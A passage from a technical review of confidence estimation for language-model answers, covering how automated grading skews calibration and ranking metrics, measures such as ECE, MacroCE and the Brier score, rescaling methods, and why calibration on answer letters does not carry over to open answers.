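| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 |
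| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | −0.6 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.5 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore, threshold 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
| Model judge | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |

The human graders agreed with each other at 0.83 to 0.86, so the model judge and AlignScore did about as well as another person. Several earlier papers on uncertainty had used ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.5. That was useless here because the models answered in full sentences, which rarely reach an F1 of 0.5 against a reference of one or two words.

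The ranking of the uncertainty methods changed with the grader, and raw sequence probability, perplexity and trained classifiers moved most. Answer length alone, used as an uncertainty score, was competitive under the word-overlap and representation-based graders but came last under AlignScore and the model judge. Raw sequence probability had a rank correlation of −0.9 with the number of tokens. Santilli and colleagues suggest that this length bias may explain why an earlier benchmark ranked raw sequence probability so highly.

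The bias is probably smaller for one-phrase answers, whose lengths vary less. In Aichberger and colleagues' short-answer experiments, the greedy answer's likelihood beat the best sampling-based measure by 0.02 with word-overlap grading and by 0.01 with a model judge. The difference between these margins is in the expected direction but too small to be good evidence.

### Which answers an automated judge gets wrong

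*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation published between 2020 and March 2026. Of these, 61 did not use human marking, and only 14 of those 61 compared their automated marks with human ones.

They then collected human marks for answers from four Llama and Qwen models to 100 TriviaQA questions, 100 ambiguous AmbigQA questions and 100 unambiguous ones. For each of the 12 combinations of model and question set, they compared the AUROC of seven uncertainty methods under human and automated marking.

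An automated judge can make two kinds of error, and the effect of each depends on the confidence score of the answer:

| Error | High-scoring answer | Low-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer marked wrong | AUROC too low | AUROC too high |
| Wrong answer marked right | AUROC too high | AUROC too low |

A good confidence score is high for most right answers and low for most wrong ones, so grading errors in either direction usually lower its measured performance. With an uninformative score, the errors are more likely to cancel out. On TriviaQA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best method was confidence stated in words, with an AUROC of 0.92 under human grading. Good judges lowered that by 0.11 on average, while the worst method's AUROC fell by 0.07 from 0.69.

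Part of this pattern would occur even if the judges' errors were random. In the formula above, if u + v is 1.7, an AUROC of 0.92 falls by 0.13 and an AUROC of 0.69 falls by 0.06. But random errors cannot explain large changes in the ranking. With poor judges, the method that was best under human marking had an average rank between 4.4 and 6.4 in nine of the 12 combinations.

In the other three combinations, raw or length-normalized sequence probability was the best method and kept an average rank of 2.1 or better. Ilia and Aziz list AUROC changes for sequence probability in nine cases, and poor judges raised the AUROC in eight of them, by 0.03 to 0.32. Bad grading therefore seems to inflate the AUROC of sequence likelihood in particular, which would fit a shared length bias. Each combination had only 100 answers, so the individual figures are uncertain.

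A judge's overall accuracy is not enough to predict how it will affect such a comparison. Judges that agreed with people to a similar degree produced quite different rankings, even among the best judges, because they made different kinds of error on answers with different scores. Ilia and Aziz recommend checking whether a judge reproduces the human ranking of the methods, and found that a fairly small number of human marks was enough to distinguish good judges from bad ones.

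#### Results with human marking

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, found that automated marking of TriviaQA answers was often wrong, so they marked the answers to 455 questions by hand. The table shows their results for raw sequence probability. The last column, calculated from the error rates, is the Brier score from using the model's accuracy as the confidence for every answer.

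| Model | Error rate | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.251 | 0.164 | 0.923 | 0.132 | 0.188 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.237 | 0.306 | 0.880 | 0.234 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.891 | 0.063 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.855 | 0.057 | 0.060 |

Sequence probability ranks answers well for all four models. It had a higher AUROC than confidence stated in words for every model, and for three models it also outperformed the probability that the model assigned to its answer being true. Estienne and colleagues warn against comparing AUROC between models, since each model's answers amount to a different test set.

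Calibration varies much more. Ministral's ECE is larger than its error rate of 0.237. Overconfidence alone could not cause this, because a confidence of 1 for every answer would give an ECE equal to the error rate. Many of its answers must therefore have had scores that were too low, as one would expect when a model divides its probability among several wordings.

### A low ECE without any information

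ECE can mislead even when the grading is reliable. In the ten-answer example, giving every answer a confidence of 0.70 reduced ECE to zero. *Re-Examining Calibration* tested this approach on a retrieval-based reader that extracts answers from Wikipedia passages, giving every test answer a confidence equal to the reader's accuracy on a separate set of questions.

On Natural Questions, this constant had an ECE of 2.00% when the reader model used spans from ten passages, and 0.03% when it used only the top passage. (The 2.00% is probably an error, since the reported accuracy and confidence imply 0.51%.) Temperature scaling had ECEs of 4.69% and 5.49%, respectively. The constant had the lowest ECE of any method in both cases, although it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

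Real confidence methods can come close to this. *GrACE* (Zhang, Liu and Patras, 2025) compared several of them on TriviaQA. With Llama 2 7B, ActCab, which predicts correctness from the model's internal activations, had the lowest ECE (0.052). But it gave most answers a confidence around 0.5, and its AUROC was only 0.56. Its Brier score was 0.238, barely better than the 0.240 that a constant confidence would get.

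#### Macro-average calibration error

*Re-Examining Calibration* proposes a different measure, MacroCE, which has no bins. It averages the error separately over right and wrong answers, then gives the two averages equal weight:

MacroCE = ½ × [average of (1 − confidence) over right answers + average confidence over wrong answers]

If r is the average confidence in right answers and w the average confidence in wrong ones, this simplifies to

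MacroCE = ½ × [1 − (r − w)]

Any constant confidence therefore scores 0.50, and only a gap between right and wrong answers can improve on that. The ten-answer example shows how the two measures differ:

| Scores | ECE | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Original plus 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Constant 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

MacroCE also measures how far apart the scores of right and wrong answers are, which AUROC does not. If all right answers scored 0.71 and all wrong ones 0.69, AUROC would be a perfect 1, but MacroCE would be 0.49. A user who sees only the scores could hardly tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

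On Natural Questions, with spans from ten passages, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 27.1% to 4.0% but reduced MacroCE only from 43.6% to 42.5%. The paper's own method, ConsCal, assigns a confidence of 1 or 0 depending on whether five checkpoints from the reader's training agree on an answer. In a separate comparison, ConsCal had a lower MacroCE than temperature scaling (31.7% against 42.5%) but a higher ECE (33.1% against 4.7%).

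The formula also shows why MacroCE cannot replace a measure of calibration. Adding 0.3 to every score left MacroCE unchanged, even though it brought the scores much closer to the real accuracy. MacroCE also gives better values to exaggerated confidences. Suppose 70 of 100 answers in one group are right, and 30 of 100 in another. Accurate confidences of 0.70 and 0.30 give a MacroCE of 0.42, while confidences of 1 and 0 give a better value of 0.30. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the accurate confidences get the better value, 0.21 compared with 0.30.

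*Re-Examining Calibration* acknowledges that some applications need middling confidence. It defends MacroCE with a small study in which people judged whether the reader's answers to 100 questions were right. The five people who saw ConsCal's confidence had an F1 of 0.58, and the five who saw temperature-scaled confidence had an F1 of 0.54. This supports using ConsCal to help people accept or reject answers, but not to estimate how likely an answer is to be right.

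### Rescaling with graded examples

The three usual methods of correcting a score's scale with graded examples differ in how freely they can bend it.

**Temperature scaling**, which Jiang and colleagues applied to lists of candidates, has one adjustable number, τ. For a single score s, it divides the log-odds by τ:

log(q / (1 − q)) = (1/τ) × log(s / (1 − s))

Here q is the new confidence. This version of temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged at any temperature and cannot raise a lower score above 0.5. It therefore cannot correct a raw sequence probability of 0.30 for answers that are right 70% of the time.

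**Platt scaling** adds a second number, which shifts the scale:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

Here z is the score or a transformation of it, such as its log-odds or logarithm. Fitting chooses the a and b that make the observed marks most probable. If z is the log-odds, a = 1 and b = 1.5, then scores of 0.06, 0.30 and 0.54 become 0.22, 0.66 and 0.84.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that confidence should never fall as the score rises. It sorts the graded answers from lowest to highest score and gives each right answer a 1 and each wrong answer a 0. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces the neighboring values with their average, and it repeats this until the values never decrease. In the ten-answer example, the two lowest answers get 0, the next three get 0.67 and the top five get 1. ECE on these ten answers is then zero, but five right answers are very weak evidence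 that answers with such high scores are always right.

All three methods depend on the grading. If the grader rejects 20% of the right answers, a fitted correction will turn a perfectly calibrated 0.70 into about 0.56. The methods also depend on the questions, as the poor transfer between arithmetic datasets showed. In an extreme example from *Re-Examining Calibration*, which used resampled data, a temperature fitted where the reader was right 10% of the time raised ECE from about 0.08 to 0.64 on data where it was right 90% of the time.

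### Why rescaling cannot repair the ranking

Let g be a strictly increasing function that replaces every score s with g(s).

1. For any right answer i and wrong answer j, g(sᵢ) > g(sⱼ) exactly when sᵢ > sⱼ, and ties remain ties. AUROC depends only on these comparisons, so it doesn't change.
2. Let r(s) be the share of right answers among those with score s. The same answers have the score g(s) afterward, and the same share of them is right. The calibration gap therefore changes from |s − r(s)| to |g(s) − r(s)|, which can be larger or smaller.

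Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, as is Platt scaling when a is positive and z rises with the score, so neither changes AUROC. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may change AUROC slightly. In the ten-answer example, AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.95 because two wrongly ordered pairs become ties.

If a score is lower for some answers only because they are longer, rescaling it with a strictly increasing function doesn't fix the problem, because the ranking stays the same. For example, if a wrong surname has a raw probability of 0.50 and a correct twenty-token book title has 0.36, the surname still scores higher after rescaling.

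Good calibration across all answers can hide errors related to answer length. Suppose half the answers with a score of 0.36 are long titles that are right 90% of the time, and half are short names that are right 40% of the time. The best single confidence for this score is 0.65, which is perfectly calibrated for the whole group but 25 percentage points too low for the titles and 25 too high for the names. Correcting this requires a method that takes length as a separate input, as the decision trees of Jiang and colleagues did.

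### Sequence likelihood before and after Platt scaling

Zhang and colleagues report sequence likelihood before and after Platt scaling for three models on two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ (science). The models received no answer options and used greedy decoding. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the values before and after scaling.

| Model and questions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
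| Phi-3 3.8B, TriviaQA | 0.146 → 0.108 | 0.206 → 0.224 | 0.815 → 0.815 |
| Phi-3 3.8B, SciQ | 0.145 → 0.108 | 0.238 → 0.246 | 0.737 → 0.737 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.126 → 0.140 | 0.219 → 0.235 | 0.733 → 0.733 |
| Llama 2 7B, SciQ | 0.165 → 0.101 | 0.267 → 0.248 | 0.614 → 0.614 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.157 → 0.133 | 0.173 → 0.170 | 0.794 → 0.794 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SciQ | 0.246 → 0.090 | 0.273 → 0.234 | 0.695 → 0.695 |

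AUROC was identical in all six cases, as the proof implies. ECE fell in five, by up to 0.156, but the Brier score got worse in three.

For Phi-3, ECE improved while the Brier score got worse on both sets of questions. Rescaling scores with a strictly increasing function changes neither the resolution nor the uncertainty part of the Brier score, so the calibration part must have grown. ECE can still improve in this case if rescaling moves many scores into the same few bins, where scores that are too high and too low cancel out.

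After scaling, all six Brier scores were within 0.006 of the score from always predicting the model's accuracy. The fitted curves were probably too flat, since confidence scores with an AUROC of about 0.8 should allow a clearly better Brier score than a constant prediction. ROUGE grading adds some doubt about the AUROC values, because longer answers may have received both lower likelihoods and lower marks.

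Improving the ranking requires information that the original score lacks. Zhang and colleagues' method, GrACE, trains the model on graded answers to produce a confidence value after each response. On SciQ with Llama 2, its AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.614 for sequence likelihood. On TriviaQA with Phi-3, where sequence likelihood already ranked answers well, the values were almost the same (0.819 and 0.815).

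## Why calibration on answer letters does not carry over to open answers

Several studies have found language models well calibrated on multiple-choice questions that they answer with a letter. It is tempting to expect the same of answers that the models write themselves, since the same softmax function produces both kinds of probability. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The probabilities that a model gives to its next token are calibrated.
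2. The product of calibrated token probabilities is a calibrated probability for the whole string.
3. An answer is correct exactly when it matches the reference string.

If all three were true, the raw sequence probability would be a calibrated confidence that the answer is correct.

An answer letter such as "B" is a single token, so there are no token probabilities to multiply together. The options form a complete list and exclude one another, and one is marked right, so choosing the marked letter is the same event as being correct. Only the premise about token probabilities still needs evidence, and a researcher can test it directly by comparing letter probabilities with accuracy. An open answer usually has several tokens and several possible wordings, so each premise can fail separately.

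### The letter result and its conditions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known result on calibration with answer letters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt listed the options as (A), (B) and so on, and the confidence was the probability the model assigned to the label. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench (a large public collection of tasks), MMLU, TruthfulQA, and two tests of reading and logic. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and improved further when the prompt included five solved examples.

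Kadavath and colleagues did not expect calibration on answer letters to carry over to open answers. They considered it crucial that the model sees the options before it chooses. Without them, the model would divide its probability between versions of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". They also thought that single-token labels made calibration easier. Jiang and colleagues found poor calibration even with a fixed list of candidates, so a list alone is not sufficient.

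The result depends heavily on which options are listed. In a further experiment, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". On MMLU, accuracy dropped sharply and the probability of that option became much less calibrated. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and 20 solved examples in the prompt did not help.

When every option is a specific answer, a model only has to compare them. But if the options for the author of *The Origin of Species* are Wallace, Huxley and "none of the above", the model has to judge that both names are wrong, and knowing which is likelier doesn't help. Open questions require a similar judgment, because the right answer may not be among those the model considers.

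### Calibrated on text or on questions

The premise about token probabilities has some support for base models, whose training rewards accurate prediction of the next token. But *Full-ECE* (2024) defines token-level calibration as agreement between the predicted distribution for each token and the distribution in the corpus. This differs in two ways from what a user of a question-answering system needs.

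The corpus contains far more than answers to questions, so a model can be calibrated over all of it and still be miscalibrated on a small part. Suppose 95% of the tokens to which the model assigns a probability of 0.80 come from ordinary prose, where they are right 81% of the time. The other 5% are answers to factual questions and are right 61% of the time. The overall rate is 0.95 × 0.81 + 0.05 × 0.61 = 0.80, so the model is calibrated on the text as a whole but overconfident by 19 percentage points on the questions. This is why the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues needs to assume that the test questions resemble the training data.

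The corpus also contains false statements. If 30% of the sentences stating Australia's capital gave Sydney and the rest gave Canberra, a model that matched the text perfectly would assign a probability of 0.30 to "Sydney" and 0.70 to "Canberra". These probabilities would be correct as predictions about text, but they would be calibrated as confidence only if, over many questions, answers given in 30% of such sentences were true about 30% of the time, and likewise for other percentages.

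### Letter probabilities after post-training

Post-training can worsen calibration even on answer letters. Kadavath and colleagues tested a model they had trained from one of their base models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its letter probabilities looked very miscalibrated, which they attribute to reinforcement learning concentrating probability on whatever earns the most reward. Using a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions.

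When four options have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, that temperature lowers the top one to about 0.68. The same setting would have a much larger effect on a written answer because it acts on every token. If it lowered each of five token probabilities from 0.97 to 0.675, their product would fall from 0.86 to 0.14. We therefore can't use a correction that works for letters to choose the right one for strings.

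Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh tested many more chat models in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. The version published in 2025 covers 15 models, but these details are from an earlier version with 14. They used five multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, and two phrasings of the prompt. A program found the answer letter in each response and recorded that letter's probability.

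The letter probabilities were consistently too high. Across models, accuracy correlated strongly with AUROC (0.83), but its correlation with calibration error was only −0.21, which could easily be chance. The table shows averages over the datasets and phrasings for some of the models.

| Chat model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 0.291 | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.406 | 0.573 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.583 | 0.694 |
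| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.672 | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.673 | 0.757 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.784 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.866 | 0.855 |

SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost the same accuracy but very different AUROC, so accuracy is only a rough guide to how well the probabilities rank answers. AUROC also depends on the questions, and averaged only 0.58 on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to.

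Uncalibrated letter probabilities were still useful for deciding when a model should decline to answer. Plaut and colleagues gave one point for a right answer, none for declining and minus two for a wrong answer, and used just 20 graded questions to choose the threshold for declining. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2.

They tested no base models, so their results alone cannot show that post-training caused the overconfidence. They infer this by comparing their results with those of Kadavath and colleagues, who used different models and prompts. The one reinforcement-trained model in the earlier study provides cleaner evidence because it can be compared directly with its own base model.

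A letter's probability can also change for reasons unrelated to the answer. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) separates uncertainty about which option is right from uncertainty about the format of the reply:

P(reply | question) = P(reply | question, format) × P(format | question)

If a model replies with a letter in parentheses 80% of the time, and chooses (B) in 90% of those replies, the probability of (B) is 0.72. Dividing this by the total probability of all the letters, 0.80, recovers the 0.90. Post-training can change both how often the model replies with a letter and how often it then chooses (B), so a higher probability for (B) may only mean that the model has learned to reply with a letter more often.

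For current models, there is little published evidence either way. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 included some.

### Multiplying calibrated token probabilities

Even if every token probability is calibrated on exactly the questions of interest, the product of those probabilities can be badly miscalibrated. In an invented example, two equal-sized groups of questions have two-token answers. Group A might be about famous people and group B about obscure ones. In both groups, the first token is right as often as its probability implies.

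| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.9 | 0.5 | |
| First token right | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Probability of the second token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second token right, after a right first token | 63 of 90 (70%) | 7 of 50 (14%) | 70 of 140 (50%) |
| Raw sequence probability | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.35 on average |
| Whole answer right | 63% | 7% | 35% |

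These probabilities pass a test of token calibration. Tokens with a probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and tokens with a probability of 0.5 are right half the time. The 0.5 tokens are the first tokens of group B, of which 50 out of 100 are right, and the second tokens of both groups, of which 70 out of 140 are right, for a total of 120 out of 240.

Whole answers that score 0.45, however, are right 63% of the time, and those that score 0.25 are right only 7% of the time, so both scores are off by 18 percentage points. The second token's probability is too low in group A and too high in group B, and pooling the groups hides both errors. Even the average score over all 200 answers equals the overall accuracy of 35%.

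In this example, the score ranks the better group first, but token calibration does not guarantee even that. If the second tokens were right 25% of the time in group A and 95% of the time in group B, the pooled rate would still be 50%, since (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.95) / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.5. Answers scoring 0.45 would then be right 22.5% of the time, while those scoring 0.25 would be right 47.5% of the time.

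The product would be calibrated under a stronger condition. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two token probabilities. If, for every combination of the two,

P(first token right | p₁, p₂) = p₁  and  P(second token right | first token right, p₁, p₂) = p₂

then the chain rule gives P(both right | p₁, p₂) = p₁ × p₂. The second token has to be calibrated separately among answers with a confident start and answers with a hesitant one. Ordinary tests sort tokens by their own probability and ignore the tokens before them. A letter has no earlier answer tokens, so for letters the ordinary test is enough.

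Products of token probabilities may still be calibrated in some cases, but checking this requires testing whole strings rather than individual tokens.

#### Whose earlier tokens?

Tests of token-level and sequence-level calibration often use different text. *Calibrated Interpretation* (2022), a study of models that translate sentences into executable programs, measures token-level calibration by giving the model the correct beginning of the program at each step. For sequence-level calibration, it uses the program the model wrote.

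The same procedure would make a model that answers questions look better than it is. If the model begins its answer about *The Origin of Species* with "Alfred", the token test records one mistake and replaces it with "Charles". The model then correctly predicts "Darwin" with a probability of 0.95. In real use, it would have continued from "Alfred" to "Russel Wallace", probably giving both tokens high probabilities.

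An early example from machine translation shows that a small error in one token probability can change a system's answer. In *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), the correct output is "That's awesome". The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "That's" and 0.4 to "It's", but the ideal values are 0.7 and 0.3. The word "awesome" has probability 0.6 after "That's", and "ok" has probability 0.91 after "It's". The products are 0.360 for "That's awesome" and 0.364 for "It's ok", so a search for the most probable string chooses the wrong one. With the ideal values, the products would be 0.42 and 0.27. "That's" ranks above "It's" in both cases, so the error can't be detected from the ranking of the first tokens.

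Errors can also build up as a model continues from its own output. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) tests whether the entropy of a model's generated text matches its average loss on human text. Entropy per token rises as the generated text gets longer, because one unfamiliar token makes the following predictions less certain. In tests of models with up to 70 billion parameters, increasing size hardly helped. On two text datasets, calibration error was roughly proportional to model size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times as large would have only about 11% less error. This drift is probably negligible in a three-token name, but it matters more for answers that follow pages of reasoning.

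### Matching the reference and being correct

Open answers can't be judged correct only when they match the reference, because the same answer can be worded in many ways, such as "New York" and "NYC". *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) illustrates the difference from the usual letter format with a hypothetical multiple-choice test in which one option is a synonym of another.

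Suppose a model gives 0.80 to one option and 0.20 to another, and on such questions the first option is right 80% of the time. Adding a synonym of the first option might split the 0.80 equally between the two synonyms. If the answer key accepts only one of them, chosen arbitrarily, each synonym matches the key 40% of the time, so its score of 0.40 is perfectly calibrated for matching the key. But each synonym is correct 80% of the time, because whenever one is right, the other is too.

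A model splits its probability among different wordings of the same answer, which makes the score of any single string too low. Post-training tends to make probabilities too high, and the two errors can cancel. Suppose a post-trained model names the same person in 90% of its samples for a question, and is right on 60% of such questions. If two-thirds of the samples naming that person use the same wording, that string scores 0.60, which looks perfectly calibrated. A prompt that makes the wording uniform would raise the score to 0.90 and reveal the overconfidence. A low calibration error for raw sequence probability under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of good calibration under another, even for the same model and questions.

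A model can avoid the wording problem by judging an answer after writing it. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) distinguishes the "answer logit", the normalized log-probability of the answer, from the "indirect logit", the log-probability of the token "True" when it follows the answer. The paper introduced the indirect logit partly to handle questions with several correct answers. In the example about primes below ten, the probability of "True" after "7" could be close to 1 even though the model writes "7" only a quarter of the time.

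### Turning open answers back into letters

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, tried to recover the advantage of letters by turning each open question into a multiple-choice or yes-or-no question. They first sampled four answers from the model and removed duplicates. Then they compared three ways of scoring them:

- **Sample and Select** lists the sampled answers with letters and asks the model to choose. The score is the log-probability of the chosen letter.
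- **Sample and Eval** shows the model one answer at a time and asks whether it is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes".
- **The hybrid** picks an answer by its letter, then scores it by the probability of "Yes".

A list of sampled answers lacks the properties that make letters easy to calibrate. The order of the answers affects the choice, so Ren and colleagues shuffled them and averaged the results. Several answers may also be right, which splits the probability between them. If "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin" are both listed, each might get 0.45, while a single right answer would get 0.90 for the same degree of certainty. If all the answers are wrong, the model has to choose a wrong one, so some versions add "none of the above" and treat a high probability for it as a sign that the chosen answer is wrong.

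The main test used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. A GPT-3 model trained on human judgments graded the answers, and its grades match human judgments 90–95% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of the answers each score selects, then the score's AUROC. OpenAI's interface did not return the probabilities needed to test "none of the above" on GPT-3.

| Score | PaLM-2 Large | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
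| Sequence log-likelihood | 0.482 / 0.398 | 0.672 / 0.405 |
| Length-normalized | 0.528 / 0.501 | 0.672 / 0.421 |
| Sample and Select | 0.583 / 0.532 | 0.722 / 0.480 |
| Sample and Select, with "none of the above" | 0.581 / 0.726 | – |
| Sample and Eval | 0.591 / 0.738 | 0.678 / 0.485 |
| Hybrid | 0.583 / 0.738 | 0.722 / 0.517 |
| Hybrid, with "none of the above" | 0.581 / 0.753 | – |

For PaLM-2, the best version raised AUROC from 0.40 to 0.75, but letters alone contributed little of this gain. Sample and Select and the hybrid choose the same answers and differ only in how they score them. Sample and Select uses the letter's log-probability, which had an AUROC of 0.53, while the hybrid uses the probability of "Yes", which had 0.74. Letters worked well for choosing among answers to one question but poorly for comparing answers to different questions, as expected when a question can have several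 right answers.

The "None of the above" option helped here, although it harmed calibration in the experiments of Kadavath and colleagues. The two results are compatible because a model that uses an option too rarely gives it too low a probability, but can still give it a higher probability on the questions where the probability should be higher.

GPT-3 gained much less. Its best AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance, so turning answers into yes-or-no questions is not a reliable remedy. TruthfulQA is also an extreme test for sequence likelihood, because a popular misconception is often the text a model is most likely to write. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get higher likelihoods than correct ones. Yes-or-no questions would have less room to improve on sequence likelihood for ordinary trivia, where it already ranks answers well.

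Ren and colleagues did not measure calibration error because some of their scores are not probabilities. Other evidence suggests that the probability of "True" or "Yes" is not calibrated by default. Kadavath and colleagues found that their 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated when it judged options written by people, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes. When it judged its own answers without solved examples, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are harder to judge because the model already rates them as plausible. Solved examples improved calibration considerably, and showing the model several of its other samples also helped on short answers.

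### Scoring the answer with the base model

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to correct the miscalibration caused by post-training. Base models have been found to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and the paper tests whether this extends to free-form ones. The post-trained model writes the answer, and its base model then computes a probability for each answer token, given the same question. The confidence is the arithmetic mean of these probabilities, so the method requires no graded answers. The table compares the calibration error of the post-trained model's own scores with that of the base model's scores for the same answers. The first four datasets are free-form, graded by a language model, and MMLU is multiple choice.

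| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 → 0.031 | 0.341 → 0.112 | 0.212 → 0.027 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 → 0.246 | 0.556 → 0.316 | 0.440 → 0.230 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 → 0.187 | 0.449 → 0.198 | 0.364 → 0.159 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 → 0.296 | 0.601 → 0.322 | 0.446 → 0.213 |
| MMLU | 0.107 → 0.038 | 0.257 → 0.039 | 0.247 → 0.047 |

The base model's scores were better calibrated in all 15 cases, with an average ECE of 0.164 compared with 0.370 for the post-trained models. Each comparison used the same answers, grades and averaging method, so this is good evidence that post-training raises token probabilities on free-form answers as well as on letters. Asking the post-trained models whether their answers were true still gave an ECE of 0.21 to 0.25 on TriviaQA and 0.31 to 0.57 on the other free-form datasets.

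The table also shows that good calibration on answer letters carries over unevenly to open answers. With base-model scores, ECE on MMLU was below 0.05 for all three models. Two of them did as well on TriviaQA, but ECE on the other free-form datasets was between 0.16 and 0.32. Post-training can't fully explain this remaining error, because the scores come from base models, and neither can the open format, because TriviaQA is open too.

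The arithmetic mean is a more likely cause. It stays high when most tokens are easy to predict, as in the Chandrasekhar example, and the resulting overconfidence is worst on datasets where the model is often wrong. Results from Nakkiran and colleagues also support this explanation. Their base models were well calibrated even on SimpleQA when the score was the total probability of an answer, although those models scored their own answers, not a post-trained model's.

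#### Scale or ranking

Base-model scoring may correct the scale of the scores more than their ranking. On TriviaQA, Tan and colleagues also applied temperature scaling, fitted on graded answers, to the post-trained models. This gave Brier scores of 0.170, 0.185 and 0.194, almost the same as the 0.172, 0.179 and 0.195 from base-model scoring. If the base models had been much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, their Brier scores should have been clearly lower.

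On MMLU, by contrast, temperature scaling and the base model gave similar ECEs for Llama (0.031 and 0.038), but the base model had a lower Brier score (0.147 versus 0.202), so its letter probabilities probably ranked answers better. Going back to the base model therefore seems to help most with answer letters, where the problem was already smallest.

Tan and colleagues also report that, at any threshold between 0.5 and 0.95, the answers accepted using their method's scores are more often right than those accepted using the model's own scores. This comparison favors whichever method gives lower scores, because fewer of its answers pass the same threshold. Comparing the methods at an equal number of accepted answers would be more informative.

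#### A cheaper version and its limits

Running a second model on every answer takes time. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a linear map from the post-trained model's last internal layer to that of the base model, then applied the base model's output layer to the result. Average ECE was 0.186, only slightly worse than with the full base model. On datasets not used to train the map, ECE was practically unchanged, whereas temperature scaling did worse by 0.089 on average. This suggests that post-training preserves much of the original information.

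On TriviaQA, the ECE of the OLMo 2 models' own scores was 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after training on preferences, and 0.212 after training on verifiable rewards. Much of the error was therefore already present after supervised fine-tuning. In contrast, Nakkiran and colleagues found that fine-tuning Mistral on example responses did not harm calibration. The studies used different model families and scores, so fine-tuning itself may not explain the disagreement.

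Base-model scoring needs the weights of both models, which rules out most commercial systems. Tan and colleagues did not test long answers or answers given after reasoning, and they do not explain why base models are better calibrated.

### Comparisons that change one thing at a time

When a letter result comes from one study and a free-form result from another, the model, the prompt, the visible options and the score usually all differ. This can happen within a single study too. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o on short-answer questions from TriviaQA. The design suits the paper's main subject, how people judge a model's confidence, but a difference in calibration between the two formats could just as well come from the models or the questions.

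*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* comes closer to a controlled test by using MMLU both with and without answer options. When models answered with a letter, AUROC often improved as they became more capable. Without the options, perplexity generally did not predict correctness and did not improve with capability. The questions are the same in both versions, but the score changes from the probability of one token to an average over several. Questions written for a list of options may also be ambiguous without it, which could explain why perplexity did so badly there although sequence likelihood ranked short answers well in other tests.

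Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, found higher calibration error on multiple-choice questions than on the same questions answered in one sentence. The comparison used only GPT-3.5 Turbo, the one model of their main three that returned token probabilities, and a single Chinese dataset on maternity and infant care. This is weak evidence that calibration is generally worse on answer letters, but it is a counterexample to the idea that it is always better.

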